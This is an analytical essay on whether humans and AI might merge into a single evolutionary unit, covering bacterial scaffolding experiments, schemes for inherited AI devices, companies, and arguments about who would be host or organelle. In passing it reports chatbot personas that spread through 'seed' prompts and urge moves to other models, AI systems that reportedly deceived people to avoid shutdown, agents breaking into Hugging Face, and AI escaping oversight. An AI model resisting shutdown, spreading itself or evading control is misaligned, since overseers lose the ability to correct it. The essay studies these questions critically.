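Selection changes a population only if offspring inherit what made their parents successful. Animal breeders write this as R = h²S. S is the difference between the parents' average for a trait, counting each parent once per offspring, and the population's average. h² is the fraction of that difference that the offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the population's average. Suppose S is 10 points for some feature of people's AI systems. If children's systems keep 80% of the difference, the next generation's average rises by 8 points. If every child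 gets the same new system from a developer, h² is zero, and the next generation's average doesn't depend on which parents had the most children.

### Reeds in a pond and bacteria in wells

Rainey's 2023 theory is that an outside arrangement can supply the missing properties until the partners evolve their own. He calls this ecological scaffolding. His example is a pond where bacteria need a surface to grow on near the air, so they form a mat around each reed. A mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks, and cells from another mat colonise the empty reed. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, and a new mat resembles the one its first cells came from. Selection therefore acts on whole mats, although the cells have no means of making a mat reproduce. Over time, it could favour mats that reproduce by themselves and no longer need the reeds.

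In an experiment for Rainey's paper, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell applied the idea to two partners. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the other 30. In a control series, they chose the 30 wells at random.

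Green cells grow faster than red ones, and after 35 rounds they had taken over all the control wells. The wells chosen for their colour still contained both, because selection among communities had held back the green cells.

The experiment doesn't show that red and green cells came to need each other, or that the wells would have stayed yellow once the researchers stopped choosing them. Rainey expects further selection to favour interactions between the strains that make offspring wells more like their parents. In a 2020 mathematical model by Rainey, Guilhem Doulcier and two others, such interactions evolved and the resemblance lasted after the scaffold was removed, but the bacteria have not yet done the same. The researchers also chose the goal and eliminated half the communities in every round, which is far harsher than selection in any modern human population.

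### Rainey's scheme for families

In Rainey's scheme for people, the law takes the place of the reeds. It requires everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its owner. When people have a child, they must copy the contents of one or both of their devices to the child's. The pairs of person and device differ because each device has learned from a different person. They reproduce because every birth leads to a new copy, and the child's device resembles a parent's just as the child resembles the parent.

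Selection can then act on the pair. If some combinations of person and software lead to more surviving children, those combinations become more common. A genetic variant that helps people do well with a device could spread even if it harmed people without one. Jeon's amoebae similarly adapted to their bacteria until they could not live without them. Eventually people without a device would have few children, and parents would pass devices on even if no law required it.

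Parents already do some of this when they give a child an old phone with their apps and accounts still on it. Rainey also considers the objection that people have long handed down useful objects. Hammers, for example, also affect their owners' survival, and their design changes in response to use. He answers that AI can learn from a particular person and respond at once, so the two could adapt to each other quickly.

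The speed at which AI systems adapt is a good reason to expect people to become dependent on them faster, but it may weaken the inheritance that a combined human-AI unit would need. A device that adapts quickly to a child will soon reflect the child more than the parent it came from, whereas a hammer changes so little that a grandchild can use the same one.

### Updates, friends and slow generations

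Most people who use an AI assistant have no system of their own to pass on, because they share a model with millions of others and the developer runs it on its own computers. The personal part is mainly settings and a record of past conversations. Suppose parents pass this part on, but each monthly update erases 1% of the remaining differences between families' systems. After 25 years, or 300 updates, only about 5% of the original differences would remain. The average in the earlier example would then rise by half a point instead of 8.

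AI systems also spread between people who aren't related. A teenager may drop the family's assistant for the one her friends use. Rainey says that people and the microbes in their bodies would evolve as units if babies acquired microbes only from their mothers. But people pick up microbes from many sources, and keeping an AI system within a family would be at least as difficult as keeping microbes within one.

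Time is another obstacle. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations of 25 years take 875 years. Even if an inherited AI feature gave people 10% more children and every child kept it, it would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to spread from 1% of the population to half. The law would have to stay in force for much of that time.

Rainey himself rejects a comparable scheme for whole societies, in which a government would assign people to closed groups, forbid migration and marriage between them, and split the successful groups in two. He finds it hard to see how anyone could sustain such rules from outside, and sees almost no chance that people would follow them voluntarily. A duty to copy a device is much easier to accept, but it too would need enforcement across many changes of government and technology.

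Developers choose which versions of an AI system to release based on tests, sales and their own judgement. This is selection, like plant breeding, but it acts on the software rather than on the person and AI system as a unit.

### AI that persists, reproduces or passes to children

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey goes beyond the family scheme. "Autogenic" means that a lineage produces the new component itself, as people have produced AI, whereas the ancestor of mitochondria came from outside. His clearest biological precedent is transmissible cancer. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as an animal's own cells and became a separate lineage that spreads between animals and continues to evolve. Rainey thinks a lineage that arises this way could instead become part of its producer's reproduction, and he considers three routes by which people and AI might form a unit.

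In one route, AI persists without reproducing, as when a developer repeatedly retrains a large system and keeps the improvements each time. Such AI could still affect which people have the most children. Cattle herding did this by favouring adults who could digest milk, yet people and cattle did not become one unit. Rainey considers it a borderline case if institutions allow people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

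McShea (2023), writing about human societies in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, says that selection can favour things that last longer, grow larger or leave more offspring, but that only reproduction is good at building complex adaptations. A population of offspring can try many variations at once, whereas a single enduring thing has to try them one after another. AI developers partly escape this limit by testing many versions before they release one, but those improvements come from design and don't turn the system and its users into a reproducing unit.

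Another route begins with AI systems that copy themselves and vary. Rainey (2023) warned in the magazine Max Planck Research that such systems would evolve by natural selection and could spread beyond human control. In his 2026 paper, he suggests that they could also form partnerships with people, as separate organisms do with each other. The partners' interests might diverge, so the partnership would need something like sanctions or partner choice to stay stable.

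In the remaining route, the family scheme, AI becomes part of how children develop. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The result could be much the same as that of a partnership with self-copying AI, since in both cases people and AI would reproduce as a composite.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology has announced a workshop on the subject in Plön for November 2026. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* advertises a meeting at Harvard from 8 to 10 October 2026, based on the premise that AI can be seen as a major evolutionary transition. Its definition of a major transition includes any change that produces a new system of inheritance, even without a new kind of individual. AI could meet that definition by changing how people store and pass on knowledge, while people and AI systems remained separate.

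### Companies that leave descendants

Companies may be better candidates than families. They already differ and compete, but Rainey points out that they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a company's AI system contained its routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy the system elsewhere and recruit staff to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one, and competition would favour the companies that most reliably produced successful copies.

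Treating a company as the inherited unit avoids several of the problems with families. A company could found another within months and pass on its methods almost exactly by copying files. The developer might still update the underlying AI model for everyone, but a company that ran its own copy could refuse the update.

Restaurant chains already copy manuals, recipes and training into new branches, but the branches don't usually found other branches, because head office decides where to open the next one. In McShea's terms, such a chain is growing, like a stand of aspen that spreads by sending up new stems. Selection among companies would require the copies to become independent competitors that found further companies. Many companies would have good reasons to prevent this, since a copy could take their customers.

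The people in such a company would not inherit their place in it. Each new company would hire its staff from the general population, as a pea plant takes up rhizobia from the soil. Rainey expects companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI system's routines and decisions. This could change working life within a few years without affecting anyone's genes or number of children. A change in the workforce would therefore not be evidence that humans were evolving into parts of companies.

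### Chatbot personas that spread

Some AI-generated text may already spread in a way that resembles reproduction. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes examining hundreds, if not thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From about April 2025, many users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being. The personas these chatbots adopted in conversation were strikingly preoccupied with spirals. The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o.

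Users then helped the personas spread. They posted "seeds", prompts intended to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", stored descriptions that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. The chatbot often seemed to suggest the move to another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the right sort of persona. Some users also published long texts, hoping developers would train later models on them.

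If people copy the seeds that work best, seeds can evolve, and this would be a modest version of Rainey's self-copying AI. But seeds spread between strangers rather than from parent to child, so their success doesn't depend on whether their users have healthy families. Lopez believes most of the relationships she found were parasitic, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs. She also found many that seemed fairly harmless, and the cases she reports include chatbots that helped prevent a suicide and chatbots that contributed to one.

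The evidence is weak. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, and people who post about their chatbots are unlikely to be typical users, so her survey cannot show how common such cases are. She found few full transcripts. She attributes the sudden increase to an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, but bases this on timing alone.

It is also unclear how much of the resemblance among the personas comes from people copying them. GPT-4o apparently produced such personas without any seed, so users who had never seen one another's prompts could have ended up with similar characters. A researcher could test for inheritance by adding an unusual but harmless phrase to some seeds and checking whether it appears in later seeds and personas. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which provides another test, because personas that spread mainly by copying should continue to appear on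 other models.

A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that the users may believe they are helping vulnerable conscious beings, and calls this misguided altruism instead of parasitism. Both explanations can be true, because a text can spread by appealing to people's kindness and still harm them. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, notes that the talk of parasites has mostly been descriptive and asks what the comparison predicts.

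### Have human societies already become individuals?

In *Human societal development*, Yohay Carmel tests the idea that society is becoming a larger individual, with or without AI, by comparing the history of the largest human societies with the origins of multicellular bodies and insect colonies. Over 12,000 years, the largest society grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherers had between two and four specialised roles, while a current American list contains 5,412 occupations. Carmel also argues that hardly anyone has been able to leave society and found a fully independent one since the first Mesopotamian cities appeared nearly 6,000 years ago. He concludes that such a transition, driven by culture and technology, may be under way.

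These trends are real, but they are limited evidence of a transition. Carmel recorded only new highs in size, so his measure could not fall. The world's population also grew enormously, which would have enlarged the largest state even if its people had become no more integrated. Carmel acknowledges that each trend could have other causes, and that no human society has a separate reproducing class like a colony's queens. He predicts that as societies become more complex, they will control their members more, meet more of their basic needs, win more disputes against them and protect them better from the climate. Richer and better organised states might do most of this without such a transition.

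*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, a 2025 article, objects that a society does not become a reproducer just because its members cannot live apart. McShea adds that human groups are poorly separated. A person may belong to a family, a tennis club and an employer whose other members hardly know one another, whereas a liver cell belongs to one liver. AI use overlaps in the same way, because one person may use several systems and one system may serve millions of people. Human specialisation is also reversible, since a firefighter can become a pianist but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. Cells in complex bodies also have fewer internal parts than free-living single-celled organisms, while human bodies show no comparable loss, and a person could in principle survive alone in the wild.

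McShea admits that his judgements are mostly impressions and that measurements could change them. He says he aims to raise doubts, and he allows that societies may have become individuals by a different path from other organisms. The editors of the journal issue overstate his position in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, where they credit him with reasons to believe that no human transition has happened or is under way.

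### Would one unit have one mind?

Shi notes that many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals but not cognitive ones, and ranks the ways in which a person and an AI system can be connected:

| Kind of connection | What it involves | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool | The person can stop using the AI without changing how she thinks | Current tools |
| Support for thinking | The AI finds or organises information, but the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
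| Lasting routine | Each regularly affects what the other does next | Emerging |
| Shared history | Stored records make future states of both depend on their past interaction | Possible with some AI agents |
| Joint thinking | Both maintain and revise the same representations of events over time, guided by the person's goals | Not established |

A person can depend heavily on a system without reaching the last level. A driver may be lost without her navigation app, yet the app remains an outside aid. Shi would look for memories of events that both the person and the AI can use and correct. The person's memories would have to change the AI's record, and what the AI retrieves would have to change what the person later recalls or infers. The shared content would also have to carry over from conversation into planning and other activities, and the person would still have to be able to reject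 it.

A photo album can also change how someone remembers a holiday, so a study that found only that an AI system changes a person's memories would not show joint thinking. Even if someone with failing memory did come to think jointly with an AI system in Shi's sense, the partnership could still end when she died, without any child inheriting part of it.

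## Would humans be the host or the organelle?

If people and AI systems came to reproduce as one unit, they could still have very different roles within it, as the nucleus and the mitochondria do in a cell. Writers who expect some kind of merger disagree about which role people would have, and some critics doubt that AI could be a partner in a merger at all.

### People as the organelle

In Rainey and Hochberg's PNAS article, people correspond to the mitochondria. An AI spread across many computers would hold the human-AI unit's information and coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people would supply energy, bodies and children. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey adds that selection on the unit would not favour people for having made AI. Control could go to whichever part was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information.

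However, the cell is an odd precedent for AI taking over. AI is the newcomer, and in the cell the newcomer was the bacterium, which became the subordinate partner.

Two of the proposed roles also fit mitochondria poorly. People would have the children, so an AI that reached the next generation only through them would be in the mitochondrion's position. Mitochondria make the cell's fuel themselves, whereas human bodies make no electricity for AI. A fit person can pedal at about 75 watts for a working day, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than 13 million people pedalling at once. People supply AI with energy by building and running power stations, and machines might eventually do that work.

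### AI as the organelle

A post on the Node, a website for developmental biologists, instead treats humans as the host. It proposes that AI should become "a new cognitive organelle" that powers human thought without replacing it, just as the mitochondrion did not replace the nucleus.

This matches who supplies what today. AI systems run on power stations and chips that people build, and they learn from text that people wrote. The website of the book Plato and the Nerd calls the relationship between people and digital systems "a classic symbiosis", and raises the question of what would happen to humanity if computerised banking suddenly failed. People need the machines too, but cells and mitochondria also need each other, so we cannot tell which partner is the host from mutual need alone.

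The post on the Node is mainly about what designers should aim for. It says that a partnership has to benefit both sides, because a symbiosis that destroys one partner is parasitism. But hosts can keep residents without benefiting them. *Paramecium* benefits from its algae in bright light, while the algae do worse than they would alone.

People who use an AI assistant have far less power over it than the nucleus has over mitochondria. They cannot copy the model, change its training or keep an old version running, as GPT-4o's users discovered. The developer comes closest to being the host, together with the chip makers, power companies and governments it relies on. Humanity could therefore be the host of AI even if hardly any individual human is.

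### Older parts inside new wholes

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, thinks life has grown more complex mainly through symbiogenesis, the merging of organisms into new ones. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he considers the rise of human societies one of evolution's major transitions.

In 1981 the astronomer Robert Jastrow wrote that "we are the reproductive organs of the computer". Agüera y Arcas (2025) calls this not quite right, because it takes machines to make sophisticated machines, and today's city populations could not survive without tractors, trucks and irrigation pumps. On this view, people and machines already reproduce through each other. His example is the cochlear implant, a device that lets some deaf people hear. Like a kidney, an implant cannot copy itself, but there are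 more implants every year because a larger system makes them.

Agüera y Arcas also rejects the idea that AI will replace people. In *What Is Intelligence?*, a conversation with Benjamin Bratton, he says that "everything persists". Bacteria survived the rise of eukaryotes and gained new places to live, such as animals' guts. He sees the expectation that a new kind of entity will replace an older one as "dominance-hierarchy thinking", which projects the way monkeys fight over mates onto relations between species. He concedes that evolution also includes aggressive symbioses, die-offs and collapses.

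The promise that humanity will persist is less reassuring than it sounds, because it could hold whether people flourished or dwindled. Bacteria as a group have flourished, but most never merged with another organism, and those that did have had mixed fortunes. *Hodgkinia*, for example, has disappeared from many of the cicadas that once carried it. Horses survived the spread of engines, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

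Agüera y Arcas also uses a broader idea of a transition than Rainey does. When Bratton asks how anyone could tell whether people and AI were going through one, Agüera y Arcas suggests looking at how much it matters for the planet, and says the Industrial Revolution may have mattered more than termites. That criterion doesn't require people and machines to reproduce as a unit, so AI could easily meet it without producing anything biologists would call a new individual.

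In a related proposal, neither humans nor AI have a fixed role. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect AI to develop as cities do, through changing combinations of people and AI agents, rather than as one enormous mind. One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, and anyone may move between such groups several times a day. An office worker could direct AI systems in the morning and take instructions from one in the afternoon.

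Evans and colleagues say that humans "remain in the loop", but this is hard to imagine under their own forecast that eight billion people will interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. With one trillion agents, each person would have 125 to supervise, so other agents would have to supervise most of them. Evans and colleagues accept this, and propose courts, audits and other institutions in which AI systems check one another. Whether people would still be in charge would depend on who could change the rules of those institutions.

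### A tool with no interests of its own

Some critics think AI cannot be a host, an organelle or a partner. Jaeger (2023) argues that living things make themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas someone else sets an algorithm's goals. If that is right, AI has nothing to gain or lose from a merger, and is closer to a tool or to an environment that people live in, like a city or a language.

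Rainey partly agrees about present AI, but in his account it can still act as a scaffold, like the reeds in the pond. The reeds have no interests, yet they determine which mats survive. An AI system without goals could likewise affect who finds work, who meets whom and who can afford children.

Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, starts from a premise similar to Jaeger's but reaches a more worrying conclusion. AI safety researchers have long argued that a system with a fixed final goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Estep, of the Mind First Foundation, points out that today's language models have no such goal. They serve whatever purposes their users bring, and contain goals "as a river contains water". But the companies that own these models already guard them against theft and interference, improve them, and buy chips and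 energy for them, which are the things researchers feared the models would do for themselves.

According to Estep, these habits could pass to AI without anyone intending it, as companies train their systems to help with the work and then delegate more of it to them. He compares this to a car with two sets of controls, in which the automatic driver learns by copying the human driver until the human's steering wheel and pedals no longer do anything. He acknowledges that a car company would decide when to disconnect the pedals, whereas the real transfer would be nearly invisible and nobody would design it.

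Jaeger's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that present AI has a welfare or a point of view, but much less reason to think that people will stay in control. His distinction would also become harder to draw if AI systems ever built their own power plants and chips, since they would then be making themselves in a fairly literal sense, even if people had written their original goals.

### Who controls what

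"Host" and "organelle" each combine several facts about a partnership that don't always occur together, so the table below lists them separately. Its last column describes hypothetical AI systems that could mine, manufacture, generate power and maintain their own hardware without people.

| Question | Mitochondria and the cell | *Buchnera* and the aphid | People and AI today | People and AI if AI ran its own supply chain |
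|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the energy? | Mitochondria make most of the cell's fuel, from food the cell takes in | The aphid | People | AI |
| Who controls the other's copying? | Mostly the nucleus | The aphid in part, but *Buchnera* keeps many of its own copying genes | Developers control AI's copying, and AI doesn't control whether people have children | AI controls its own copying, and perhaps the resources people need to raise children |
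| Who holds the information that coordinates the whole? | Mostly the nucleus | Each partner keeps its own genes | Mostly people and their institutions | Mostly AI |
| Which partner could the other replace? | Hardly ever the mitochondria | *Buchnera*, in principle | People can replace any AI model, while AI can replace some workers but not people as a whole | AI could replace people |
| Who can leave? | Neither | Neither | People, at a growing loss | AI, and people only if they can still live without it |

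Energy supply, in the first row, is a poor guide to control. Mitochondria supply energy to their host and are subordinate to it, while the aphid supplies energy to the partner it houses. So AI's reliance on human power stations does not show that people are in charge, and supplying AI's energy in the future would not by itself make people subordinate.

An opinion piece in Live Science misses this distinction. It imagines an AI that tricks people into serving it by having them build more power stations, memory and advanced chips, and people are building all of these. But a dairy farmer who gets up before dawn to feed her cows still decides which of them will breed. Whether people serve AI or own it depends on who can stop more of it from being made.

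Developers can still pause training and shelve a model. OpenAI could still do both after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Evans and colleagues note that agents can now split into copies, give each a part of a task, and combine the results, though the copies still run on computers that somebody owns and pays for.

The row about information is changing fastest. According to Anthropic figures that Estep cites, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software by May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. The share of code is a crude measure of who is in charge, because engineers still choose what to build and review the result. But people who review code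 they could not have written may gradually understand less of the system they are responsible for, and Estep thinks meaningful oversight will be hard to maintain once AI outperforms its reviewers.

Control over copying could weaken too. A 2026 Perspective article in PNAS argues that current trends may soon lead to "evolvable AI", whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could evolve by natural selection. If selection favored the versions that spread best, developers would have less say over which ones multiplied.

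Many news reports have described AI systems that deceived people to avoid being shut down. Estep thinks these systems are probably imitating the human behaviour in their training text, and that nobody has found a clear mechanism by which a drive for self-preservation would emerge. Whether the behaviour is imitation or a real drive matters for predicting what a system will do next, since imitation might break down in unfamiliar circumstances. It matters less for control, because a system that imitates human resistance well enough could still prevent its own shutdown.

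Almost none of this evidence concerns energy and materials. No AI system runs a chip factory or an electricity grid without people, and a chip factory relies on thousands of suppliers of its own. Being able to write software is a long way from being able to replace them all. However, AI systems could gain control without doing the physical work themselves, by paying people to do it. They would still need human workers collectively but could replace any one of them, roughly as large employers can now.

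### A partner with nothing left to do

Rainey describes the mitochondrion's role as "essential but subordinate". The debate about control has mostly been about subordination, but mitochondria persist because cells need what they do. The single-celled *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondria completely, shows what can happen when that need ends. It lives in the guts of chinchillas, where there is little oxygen, and gets its energy without respiration. Its mitochondria had one essential job left, assembling the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins need. Its ancestors then acquired bacterial genes that do the same job in the cell fluid, so after more than a billion years the mitochondria were no longer necessary.

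In Rainey and Hochberg's account, people contribute energy, bodies and reproduction. Power stations already supply the energy, and robots might supply the bodies. Human reproduction would be essential to AI if AI could reach a new generation only through human families, as in Rainey's inheritance scheme. But developers can copy AI systems without waiting for anyone to be born, and a system that copied itself would not need families either. Without that role in inheritance, reproduction only produces more people, who are useful to AI only if it needs people for something else.

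If AI came to need nothing from people, the better comparison for people would be a symbiont that its host has replaced or stopped supporting, not the mitochondrion. What such a symbiont loses depends on whether it can still live alone. When cicadas acquired fungi that could do *Hodgkinia*'s work, their *Hodgkinia* disappeared, because it could not live anywhere else. When a legume gets plenty of nitrogen from fertiliser, it supports fewer nodules, but rhizobia can go on living in the soil.

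At present, people are much more like rhizobia than *Hodgkinia*. If every AI system stopped tomorrow, the disruption would be serious, but nearly everyone would survive. Survival would be less certain after AI had grown the food and run the hospitals for several generations, because there might be nobody who knew how to take over. The ability to manage without AI therefore matters because it lets people leave a bad arrangement and survive if the AI leaves.

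Neglect could still harm people who were able to live without AI, because AI systems and people use some of the same resources. A hectare of good farmland can feed perhaps five people. Covered in solar panels, it could run about 50 powerful AI chips. If the chips earned more than the farm, the landowner would have a reason to switch, and food would become a little more expensive, though nobody intended any harm. Laws could protect farmland, as they already do in many countries, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep such protections for citizens whose work they no longer needed.

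Estep is more optimistic about this. He thinks that a very capable AI without rivals would realise it faced few threats, maintain a modest defence and have no reason to expand without limit. The organisms biologists are used to take all they can, he argues, because they evolved amid constant competition, and AI need not share that history. The argument may be right for a single AI with no competitors, but it doesn't cover the present situation, in which several companies and countries compete and each has a reason to want more chips than the others.

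### Being numerous and faring well

In a release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg says that from an evolutionary perspective, a merger would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He is right from that perspective, since mitochondria lost their independence but became very numerous.

People, unlike mitochondria, can mind their position, because they have experiences, plans and preferences. Population size measures none of these. Farming, to which Rainey and Hochberg compare AI, is a useful example. Populations grew enormously after people took it up, but in many regions the skeletons of early farmers are shorter than those of the hunter-gatherers before them and show more tooth decay and more signs of disease. Farming increased fitness at once, but it may have taken thousands of years to improve life for many of the people who did the work.

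Reproductive success can also fall while most measures of welfare rise. South Koreans are far richer and live much longer than their grandparents did, but they now have fewer than one child per woman on average. If some future combination of people and AI reversed the fall in births, selection would favour it, but whether people would be glad of it would depend on how the births came about.

The Santa Fe Institute reports that Rainey and Hochberg consider it difficult to predict how adaptive such a transition would be, and that they want people to steer towards cooperative integration while keeping human agency. "Adaptive" here refers to fitness, so even a confident prediction that the merger would be adaptive would leave open whether people should want it. Integration may also conflict with keeping human agency, since parts that integrated in biology have usually lost the ability to act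 separately.

### The case for merging on purpose

Estep thinks people should pursue a merger deliberately. If development continues as it has, he expects AI to surpass people at virtually everything that gives them fulfilment, and perhaps to threaten their survival. Merging would be a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. A small number of companies are already deciding the terms, often without much thought, and he wants people to shape those terms while they still can. He proposes asking AI systems to design the technologies for merging, and spending at least as much on this as on conventional AI safety.

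Estep's best point is that people will gradually lose control if companies and governments keep delegating decisions to AI, whether or not anyone calls the process a merger. Rejecting his proposal is therefore not enough to protect human independence.

However, the proposal is vague about what would merge. Estep says the merger has already begun, because language models consist of patterns from human writing. That may make AI easier to understand and perhaps kinder, but it doesn't protect anyone. Training a model on a woman's letters doesn't keep her alive or employed. Estep also imagines future hybrids that represent one person or a group of any size and need not resemble biological humans. If such a hybrid were a copy of the woman, she would still exist outside it and be no better protected.

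If a living person really were part of the hybrid, she would be safe only as long as the hybrid did better with her than without her. Consider two trading firms that use the same software, one where a person takes a minute to approve each trade and one where the software acts at once. If the approvals rarely improve a trade, the faster firm wins the business, and the slower one will be tempted to drop the human step. Competition between hybrids would put the same pressure on their human parts. Merging doesn't remove the danger of replacement, as shown by the microbe *Monocercomonoides*, whose ancestors had mitochondria but lost them.

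Estep suggests ending this competition by helping the major AI systems merge into one coordinated global system that keeps meaningful human input. A single system would face no pressure from competitors to shed its human part. But people who disliked how it treated them could not replace it or take their support to another. Evans and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want AI systems in different branches of government to check one another and to check companies' AI systems, because no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, "should regulate itself".

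Estep's hopes for an AI without rivals also weaken his argument. If such an AI would probably leave people alone, they don't need to merge with it to survive. He lists two exceptions, an AI that saw people as a threat and one whose need for resources made Earth uninhabitable for them, so merging would be insurance against those. It might help with the first, since people who were part of the system would have less reason to oppose it. It seems less likely to help with the second, since the biological parts of the system would still need air and water.

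Irrelevance may be less frightening than Estep suggests. In their conversation, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas discuss the composer David Cope, who wrote software that imitated other composers and released 5,000 pieces in the style of Bach. Agüera y Arcas thinks a number of them are pretty good but says hardly anyone cares, because art is as much about people's relationships with one another as about the thing they make. People also still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. People could still lose the ability to earn a living, but that is a problem of income and power, which they could address without becoming part of a machine.

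People would give up autonomy, the ability to direct their own lives. Autonomy is valuable partly as protection, because someone who can refuse or leave has to be treated reasonably well. Many people also value it for its own sake. A daughter may prefer a job she chose to a better-paid one her parents picked, and few would call that simply a mistake. Estep compares people and AI to parents and children, but parents usually hope their children will become independent, not merge with them, and they expect to keep some independence themselves.

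People often hand over control willingly. A violinist follows the conductor, and a patient lets a surgeon make decisions while the patient is unconscious. These arrangements don't usually trouble anyone, because the violinist can resign and the patient wakes up. In an evolutionary merger the parts can no longer reproduce separately, so the people who chose it would also be choosing for descendants who could not leave. Those descendants might be content, but nobody could ask them beforehand.

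A less drastic option is to use AI heavily while keeping the ability to stop. That would mean training some people to work without it, maintaining alternative suppliers and limiting what any one system controls. These measures are expensive, and Estep could fairly object that companies and countries would drop them to keep up with rivals that didn't pay for them. But his global system would require a much larger agreement among the main competitors. If governments and companies could agree to merge all their most powerful AI systems into one, they could probably agree to keep a way of living without them.
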